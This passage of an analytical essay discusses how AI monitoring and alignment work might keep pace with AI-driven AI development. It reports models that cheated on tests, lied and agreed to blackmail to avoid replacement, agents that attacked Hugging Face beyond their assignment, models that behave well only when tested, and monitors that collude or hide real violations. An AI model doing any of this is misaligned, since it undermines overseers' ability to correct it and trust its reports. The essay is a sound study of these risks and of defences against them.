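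The model divides the AI labour that builds new AI into cooperative labour, which tends to produce systems that people can oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which tends to produce systems that resist oversight and pass that tendency on. The uncooperative share, u, starts at 5 per cent. The ratio of human to AI labour, h, starts at 5 and shrinks as AI labour grows, because the model keeps human labour constant.

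In each period, the amount of new uncooperative labour is

U = (1 − f) × [λ(1 − u + h) + pu]

Here λ is leakage, the rate at which people and cooperative AI systems accidentally produce uncooperative ones. Its central value is 0.062 for both people and cooperative AI systems. How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself relative to cooperative labour is given by p, which is 1 in the central case. The share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed is f, which starts at 28 per cent.

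The uncooperative share then changes according to

u′ = 1.75 × (U/F − u)

where F is all new AI labour, after subtracting work that safeguards destroy. If a larger share of new labour than of existing labour is uncooperative, u rises. The factor 1.75 sets how fast new systems replace old ones.

Three more equations determine f. They track misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed (b), misbehaviour they have fixed (s), and ways for misbehaviour to escape the monitors (e), all relative to the amount of AI labour:

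b′ = M/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = E/F − e

M is new monitoring work by people and cooperative AI, and ρ is the rate at which developers fix documented problems. E comes both from the new blind spots that more complex AI brings, even if no system is hiding anything, and from uncooperative systems' work on evasion. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative labour is twice as productive per unit at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring. The last term in each equation represents dilution, since the same stock of monitoring covers less as AI labour grows.

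Finally, f = s/(b + s + e), which completes the feedback loop. More uncooperative labour reduces monitoring and increases evasion, which lowers f and lets more uncooperative labour into the next generation.

With the starting values, 5.1 per cent of new labour is uncooperative, so the uncooperative share barely changes. People still do most of the work, which dilutes the misbehaviour that AI systems pass on. If AI did all the work and f stayed at 28 per cent, 8 per cent of new labour would be uncooperative, and the share would eventually settle at about 16 per cent. But uncooperative systems undermine monitoring, so f falls to about 19 per cent and the share settles at about 25 per cent.

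EleutherAI treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk. Any one of these changes would keep the central case below that line:

- Leakage is about half the estimate.
- Uncooperative labour reproduces itself less than 70 per cent as well as cooperative labour.
- Developers do about three times as much monitoring relative to AI development.
- Developers fix documented problems about six times as fast.

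Because developers can fix only what monitors have found, even extremely fast fixing leaves the share at about 8 per cent. Starting with fewer uncooperative systems makes no difference in the long run, since the same leakage and feedback bring the share back to the same level. Fixing somewhat more slowly than in the central case leads to full takeover by uncooperative labour, and higher leakage or more effective self-propagation can do the same.

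EleutherAI also ran the model with many combinations of plausible values, and the share stayed below 10 per cent in 35 per cent of them. If observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's level when AI labour equalled human labour, the chance of a good outcome rose to 60 per cent. Otherwise it fell to 29 per cent. But for every run that ended well, there was one that ended badly in which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's level. A developer therefore can't treat low observed misbehaviour as proof that its monitors are keeping up.

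The 25 per cent figure is a poor forecast because several inputs are close to guesses. EleutherAI has no direct measurement of how much misbehaviour today's monitors miss, so it assumes they miss half. It also assumes that all misbehaviour is the kind that spreads to later systems, though it acknowledges that this is untrue today. If only a tenth spread that way, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5 per cent. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that developers never respond to bad results by spending more on safety.

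The delay arithmetic also assumes that monitoring speeds up as much as everything else. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so faster progress leads to the same outcome sooner. But if a developer still needs three months of testing to trust a monitor, or a committee still needs a week to decide on a response, those delays take up more of the race as progress accelerates. Including them would probably make fast progress more dangerous in the model.

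EleutherAI suggests using older, better-proven systems to develop new AI. This would reduce leakage if the older systems were more trustworthy, and it would narrow the capability gap between the systems doing the work and their monitors. It would also slow the developer's progress.

### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same race without equations. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In the safety loop, developers use AI they can safely control to improve alignment, measure risk and restrain dangerous development. This lets them safely use more capable AI. Carlsmith argues that the safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

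Better monitors are part of the safety loop, but they help only if AI can improve them. Carlsmith worries that AI will learn to automate capability research much earlier than safety research. In a later essay, he calls it "a recipe for disaster" if AI accelerates capability while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. METR found that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, which suggests that this imbalance already exists in at least one kind of safety work.

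Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly improve safety but cannot yet overpower humanity. Good monitors could extend this period by limiting what dangerous systems can do. Developers could then slow capability research and use the time to improve safety. But there may be no such period, or it may be too short to use.

The evidence on the speed of the capability loop is better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually extensive access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most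 of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubled speed does not mean the loop will keep accelerating. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. He thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first stage, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold back the second.

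The safety loop could stall in a similar way. A better model might propose hundreds of new monitoring methods, but a developer would still need compute and realistic examples of misconduct to test them, and people to judge the results. If those did not grow as well, extra AI labour would improve monitoring only slowly.

### Who pays

Barak expects companies to pay for safety because AI has to be aligned to be useful. A LessWrong commenter objected that a system hiding its aims would look useful too. Another reply suggested that a system that saw usefulness as its route to power might work harder than an honest one at everything except supervising its own copies or allies. Customers would then be pleased with the work they saw and not notice its failures as a monitor.

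Commercial pressure may come too late even for mistakes that customers can see, such as an agent deleting its clients' files. Barak warns that markets adapt slowly, while AI changes every few months.

Companies may also spend too little because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose monitoring costs $20 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected damage, only $10 million of which would fall on the company. Monitoring benefits society overall, but the company saves money by not doing it. Making the company pay for the rest of the damage would correct the incentive, provided that investigators could trace the harm to its agents and the company could afford to pay. Neither is likely for the worst harms, so the law would probably also need to require a minimum level of monitoring.

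Gan compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Customers lose some service either way, since slower capability research means they wait longer for better models. If the benefit of finishing sooner is large enough, it is better to take the compute from customers alone. Otherwise it makes sense to take some from capability research too. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers alone comes within one percentage point of the best mixed rule at preventing catastrophe. This comparison is about research budgets, and a company whose new agents are too capable for its monitors to oversee may still need to slow their development.

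OpenAI's experience shows how weak a promise about compute can be. In July 2023, it announced a team to work on aligning superintelligent AI and promised the team, over the next four years, 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured so far. Because this was a fixed amount, it would equal only 2 per cent of OpenAI's total compute if that total grew tenfold. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had struggled to get the compute it needed. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

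The 20 per cent overhead that OpenAI announced in 2026 applies only to the work the new system covers. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this overhead. It therefore gives customers no reason to leave for a cheaper, less closely monitored service, but it gives OpenAI a reason to keep the system's coverage narrow. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A pause gives a company time to improve its monitors, but it costs far more than the monitors' electricity if rivals continue training.

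Anthropic has published a broader estimate that safety work used 6 per cent of its AI research compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12 per cent. One week may be unrepresentative, and a share of research compute does not measure how much Anthropic spends on monitoring the models its customers use.

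As a rough illustration, applying EleutherAI's call for about three times the safety investment directly to that figure would raise it from 6 to 18 per cent. But tripling investment may not triple monitoring. If output grew only with the square root of investment, which EleutherAI considers plausible for research, tripling output would take nine times as much compute, or 54 per cent of Anthropic's research total.

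Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. The oversight measure is the most useful for defensive co-scaling, because a company can devote a fixed share of its compute to monitors that are still falling behind the agents they watch.

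*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how auditors could check the spending. Companies would log the chip-hours each job uses and label them by purpose, with a separate category for monitoring. Dean and Larsen warn that basic logs would leave too many loopholes, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. In their example, slowing AI development means cutting capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of compute. An audit that accurate could easily detect this change, but it could miss a company halving its monitoring if monitoring used only a few per cent of compute.

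## Policing compared with one reliable alignment method

A developer could use the same computing power to train agents that need less monitoring instead of running more monitors. With a reliable enough training method, the developer might not need monitors at all. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who study how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI, call this hope the "alignment survival story". They doubt it, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with those of humans.

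The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks nobody can ever develop a reliable alignment method. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article for Scientific American, he calls alignment a fool's errand. He concludes that people can get acceptable behaviour from AI only the way they get it from each other, through "police, military and social practices" that reward good conduct, deter bad conduct and reform offenders.

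### Arvan's argument from finite testing

The article summarises a proof that Arvan published in the journal AI & Society. Its main steps are:

1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to work out what a model has learned largely by observing its outputs and internal activity.
2. They can observe it in only a finite number of situations, which leave out the most important ones, such as having real power over people.
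3. For every acceptable rule that fits the observations, infinitely many unacceptable rules fit them equally well and diverge only later.
4. Observation therefore cannot reliably show which rule the model has learned.
5. Because unacceptable rules vastly outnumber acceptable ones, the model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned.

Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie to achieve its goals. Until that moment, both rules produce the same behaviour. The date has passed, but the same comparison can be made with any later date.

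The proof draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented a colour called "grue". Anything first examined before a certain date is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the observations alone give no reason to expect the next one to be green.

Goodman's puzzle applies to everything people know from experience. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on LessWrong, points out that all past observations of gravity also fit theories in which gravity stops working next year. People reasonably prefer the simpler theory, but the questioner doubts that they can do the same with AI, because training can have complicated side effects. A better reason for caution is that a misaligned system, unlike gravity, might have a motive to behave differently once it gained power.

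Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a narrower result that doesn't need arbitrary dates. If a model can pick up clues that someone is testing it, it could behave well only when it detects a test, and its test results would match those of a model that always behaves well. Tests can therefore narrow down the rules the model might be following, but can't distinguish between rules that produce the same test results. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to follow such a conditional rule, which shows that ordinary training can produce one, but not how often it does so by accident.

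On this account, tests are still useful because they reveal failures and show how a system behaves under the tested conditions. Santos-Grueiro argues that researchers need information beyond a model's inputs and outputs to learn more. Monitors offer a partial alternative by watching agents as they work. If a system behaves well only in tests, a monitor can detect this the first time the system misbehaves in deployment, as long as it recognises the misbehaviour. This helps only if the damage is small enough to survive.

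Mathematical proof can also establish what a machine will do. A commenter on the LessWrong question cited Intel, which spent $475 million recalling its Pentium processor in 1994 because the chip divided some numbers incorrectly. Nobody could test a divider on every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so by Arvan's reasoning nobody could know that one works. Intel turned to formal verification, which means proving that a design meets its specification. By the commenter's account, it then went 30 years without another major recall over a design mistake.

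*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model's outputs always meet a given standard of alignment. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out such procedures for every non-trivial property of what programs compute. But developers could build a system entirely from operations they had already proved to be aligned, and would then know in advance that the system meets the standard.

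That undermines Arvan's claim that reliable alignment is impossible, but it doesn't give developers a method they can use today. Everyone agrees on the right answer to a division, but Melo and colleagues need a function that captures human values, and nobody has written one. Such methods also take a long time to mature. The commenter's other example, a tool in the programming language Rust, rules out a common class of memory errors. Programmers recognised the need for something like it in the 1970s, but Rust became a realistic choice for most projects only in the past decade or so.

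The weakest step in the proof is the claim that misalignment is more likely because there are more ways to be misaligned. Some people similarly think AI systems are likely to scheme because schemers could have so many different goals, and *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects that reasoning. Counting possibilities gives a probability only if each possibility is equally likely, and whether they are depends on how one divides them up.

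*Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates the problem with a classic puzzle about how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is one-third if you choose the line's two endpoints at random, one-half if you choose its distance from the centre at random, and one-quarter if you choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely. The right answer depends on how the line was chosen, just as the chance that an AI is misaligned depends on how training selects rules.

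Training seems to favour simple rules. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a preference for simple functions that exactly offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. If the preference is strong enough, infinitely many misaligned rules can have a tiny total probability. Suppose the most likely misaligned rule is a thousandth as likely as the aligned rule, and each further one is half as likely as the one before. Their total probability is then 1/1,000 + 1/2,000 + 1/4,000 + ... = 1/500 of the aligned rule's probability.

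However, Mingard and colleagues studied networks that learned simple yes-or-no functions, and the most dangerous rules for an AI agent may be simple too. "Do whatever earns approval" is no more complicated than "be honest", and both fit the training data as long as the trainers can recognise honesty. Only evidence about training can settle how likely misalignment is, and Arvan's count of possible rules doesn't provide it.

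### Whether policing follows

Even if Arvan were right about testing, his conclusion about police would not follow, because his argument would rule out trustworthy AI police as well as alignment. An AI system that has behaved well under the threat of punishment may have learned to obey the police, or to obey them only until it can defeat them, and its behavior so far fits both rules. Likewise, no record of honest reports from an AI monitor can prove that its next report will be honest.

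The advantage of policing is that a monitor can recognise copying passwords as a violation without working out which rule the agent has learned, so it needs much less knowledge than Arvan thinks alignment requires. But in his example, the system starts to lie only after it has gained power over humanity, when policing could do little about it. His argument is therefore a better reason to stop any one system from gaining that much power than to rely on catching it afterwards.

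### Defence in depth

Boaz Barak also recommends monitoring, but he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he argues that no single insight will solve AI safety, just as none has solved computer security. He expects AI safety to require defence in depth, with several imperfect safeguards arranged so that one can catch what another misses. Engineers also call this the Swiss cheese approach, because something can pass through the whole stack only where the holes in every slice line up.

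One of Barak's readers asked why this should stop an AI scientist, which might have many insights, from solving the problem. That is a fair objection to the way Barak puts it, but he also has doubts because an automated scientist would need to browse the web, import other people's software and learn from outside data, and attackers could exploit each of these. Developers would have to protect the scientist from such attacks before they could trust its discoveries about security.

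Safeguards complement each other best when they work in different ways. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should treat control over what a model can do as a separate goal from alignment, and groups such controls into three levels: filtering the training data, training the model to unlearn or withhold dangerous skills, and filtering its inputs and outputs once it is in use. A model that never learned to make a certain poison is of little help to a poisoner, even if its alignment training has failed.

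Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions a year. Restrictions on their access stop 80 per cent of them, monitors stop 90 per cent of the rest, and staff reverse the damage from half of the actions that get through. The company then suffers lasting harm 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 times a year. If the monitors failed completely, that would rise to 100, still far below 1,000. This calculation is too optimistic if the safeguards share blind spots. For example, an agent with a stolen administrator's password might get past the access restrictions and look legitimate to the monitors.

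### Why monitors need alignment too

AI monitors are also AI systems, so policing cannot remove the need for alignment. A developer that cannot tell whether its agents are trustworthy also cannot tell whether its monitors are, and a monitor that colludes with the agents gives people false confidence. If nobody could align any AI system, adding AI police would be pointless.

A monitor only has to be reliable at one narrow job, and even there its failure rate can be much higher than an unsupervised agent's. Suppose a company will accept one harmful action in ten million. Unmonitored agents have to meet that rate themselves, but if a monitor misses only one harmful action in ten, the agents can attempt one in a million.

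The monitor also makes reliability easier to demonstrate. If a system passes n tests without failure, a developer can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Without the monitor, showing that an agent does harm less than once in ten million actions would take 30 million tests without failure. With it, the developer needs three million such tests of the agent and 30 of the monitor.

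The tests have to resemble real work, though, and Santos-Grueiro's result applies to monitors as well as agents. A monitor that reported every planted violation and hid every real one would pass all 30 tests. Giving the monitor less information may help, because a monitor that sees one action and returns one verdict has fewer clues about whether it is in a test. But it will be worse at detecting a plan spread over many actions.

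Monitors also provide the backup that a single alignment method lacks. If the method fails with probability a, and monitors then fail to contain the result with probability m, the overall risk is a × m. Without monitors, m is 1. If a is 10 per cent and monitors would contain half of those failures, they reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

But if the developer trained its monitors with the same method, they would probably go wrong at the same time as the agents. With m at 95 per cent, the risk falls only to 9.5 per cent. Monitors from another company, or monitors trained with an older method that has a longer record, are therefore a better backup.

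### How better alignment reduces the monitoring needed

The two approaches also affect each other's costs. Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day, the company accepts an average of one missed violation a day, and each monitor catches half of all violations. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, n monitors together miss 0.5^n of violations. The last column of the table shows the result if all the monitors share a blind spot covering 5 per cent of violations.

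| Violations a day | Monitors needed if mistakes are independent | Monitors needed with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | No number is enough |
| 100 | 7 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the monitors' mistakes are independent, a tenfold improvement in the agents' behaviour lets the company run three fewer monitors on every action. If the monitors share a blind spot, better alignment matters even more. At 100 violations a day, five fall into the blind spot and get through no matter how many monitors the company runs. At ten a day, one gets through the blind spot every two days, and four monitors can keep the total within the limit.

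The company might use the savings to run ten times as many agents, which would bring violations back to 100 a day. Better training could also remove the clumsy violations and leave the subtle ones. If violations fell from 100 to ten a day but each monitor caught only 20 per cent of those that remained, the company would need 11 monitors, more than it had before.

False alarms also become harder to deal with. If each monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless actions, seven monitors watching the original agents raise about 99 true alarms and 70,000 false ones a day. Four monitors watching the improved agents raise about nine true alarms and 40,000 false ones. The share of true alarms falls from about one in 700 to one in 4,300.

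### Failures that nobody can undo

A city can tolerate a steady crime rate, but even a low, steady risk of a disaster from which humanity could not recover becomes unacceptable over time. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, and each year is independent, the chance of a disaster within 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. To keep the 50-year risk to 1 per cent, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 5,000.

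Monitors that hold the annual risk steady are therefore not enough, but the total risk is much lower if the annual risk declines. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of disaster over 50 years is about 9.5 per cent, or about 2 per cent if it halves each year. Monitors could help lower the risk by catching small failures early, so that developers can correct the cause before a more powerful system fails in the same way.

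AI developers make progress by failing, learning from the failure and trying again. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that they won't be able to do this with superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every ability. MIRI expects many of the important problems to appear only in systems powerful enough to cause human extinction, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try".

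MIRI thinks tests on weaker or confined systems would not help much. You can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Similarly, a superintelligence with no real chance to take over could behave well until it gets one. This is an obvious strategy, and MIRI notes that even people of modest intelligence can manage it.

MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. If a human official took an hour to respond to an alarm, the system would have had the equivalent of 14 months to prepare. Only monitors of similar speed could keep up. But MIRI expects that developers won't be able to align those monitors either, and it considers plans to align superintelligence using unaligned AI systems unsound. Barak's defence against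 a hostile superintelligence depends on other superintelligences that people can trust, and his most important disagreement with MIRI is over whether anybody can build them.

MIRI wants an international halt to AI development, rather than continued development while the field waits for one reliable alignment method. It believes the field is nowhere near having such a method, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively. To enforce the halt, governments would track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, which would also be a form of policing, directed at people and computer chips.

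MIRI has good reason to say that safe tests cannot settle how a superintelligence would behave with a real chance to take over. Its confidence about the outcome has less support, because missing evidence leaves the answer uncertain in both directions. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offers no theory that data could prove wrong. "The Problem" is open to a similar complaint, since MIRI argues that the first true test of any theory of how a superintelligence would behave would come when it could already take over. But if MIRI is right about that, nobody can safely run the test its critics want.

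Humanity has survived every AI failure so far. How much developers can learn from these failures depends on whether later ones will resemble them, and two researchers at Anthropic disagree about how much to conclude from the evidence.

### Leike and Hubinger on the evidence so far

Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, wrote *Alignment is not solved* some time after November 2025. The subtitle adds that the problem increasingly looks solvable, and part of his evidence is how quickly models improved during 2025. Early that year, models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, were cheating on software tests, lying, and in most cases agreeing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says did not age well.

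Anthropic measures alignment with automated audits. An AI agent tries to get the model to misbehave, for example by having it play a shopping assistant on the dark web, and a separate AI judge rates what happened. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Leike places even more weight on how simple the remedies were. A modest amount of new training material almost eliminated one set of dangerous behaviours, including blackmail.

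Arvan looked at earlier failures, such as threats by Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, and concluded that researchers never get any closer to alignment. The improvement in 2025 is evidence against that, unless the models had only become better at recognising tests. Leike considered this possibility and concluded that test awareness explains little of the progress, though he doesn't know whether this is true of other companies' models. Anthropic looked inside its models to estimate the effect of test awareness, and it removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests. The finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned.

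Leike's evidence for better alignment comes from a kind of AI policing, in which one AI system investigates and another judges. If both missed the same fault, a model could keep it while its scores improved. He also cites separate evidence from fixed tests and users' impressions, which makes this less likely for ordinary faults, but users would not notice a well-hidden one.

He also accepts that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. In his plan for the harder stage, people would build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, then give it the job of aligning a superintelligence. A reader objected that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would repeat the same subtle errors of judgement throughout their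 research. Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on overseeing difficult work with no clear right answer, where such errors would be hardest to find.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) begins from similar facts. Evan Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned, and expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away faults they can detect. So far, misaligned models have written down their bad intentions and fallen for made-up scenarios designed to expose them. Hubinger treats this evidence as decisive because fixing such faults shows little about whether developers could fix one that a model hid well.

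In early 2024, Hubinger set out three ways in which training might produce catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025, experience had told him much more about some than others:

| How misalignment might arise | Hubinger's 2024 estimate of catastrophe | Evidence by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A model becomes misaligned simply by learning to predict text | 5–10% | Looks increasingly unlikely; he now says 1–5% |
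| Training by reward brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
| Long training on tasks such as running a business creates an agent with its own long-term goals | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet |

Long-term tasks worry Hubinger most because they reward an agent for gathering money and influence. An agent that developed its own long-term goals would have a reason to behave well during training, to keep training from changing those goals. Developers would then see no bad behaviour to correct, and the agent's goals could drift in any direction. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions would have nothing to report until the agent thought it could succeed in pursuing its own goals.

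For this reason, Hubinger wants monitors that can look inside a model. He argues that a more capable model will be better at acting aligned, but not clearly better at hiding its thoughts about doing so. Barak is less hopeful. He suspects that the inner workings of AI systems are inherently messy, so an explanation simple enough to understand will not be reliable enough for monitoring. He still expects studying them to help with diagnosis, for instance by showing which of two training methods leads to more deception.

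Hubinger comes closer than Leike to asking for one reliable method. He thinks that once people can no longer judge the results of training, developers will need a training procedure they can trust without checking the outcome. They could test it beforehand on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. He describes measures to stop a misaligned model from sabotaging research as a second layer of defence, which would give developers more time if they had not solved the other problems.

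Later events fit parts of both accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, as Leike's optimism would suggest. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote reasoning that showed they knew they were outside their assignment, so their misconduct was still the kind Hubinger considers easy to detect. Neither case shows how often models successfully hide misalignment.

Leike gives another reason to keep monitors even if alignment research succeeds. Developers can easily improve a model's behaviour, but this also makes it easy to turn the model malicious, and he thinks it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. Someone who stole the model could do this, as could a careless or hostile developer. The original training would then offer no protection, and stopping the altered model would depend on defences outside it.
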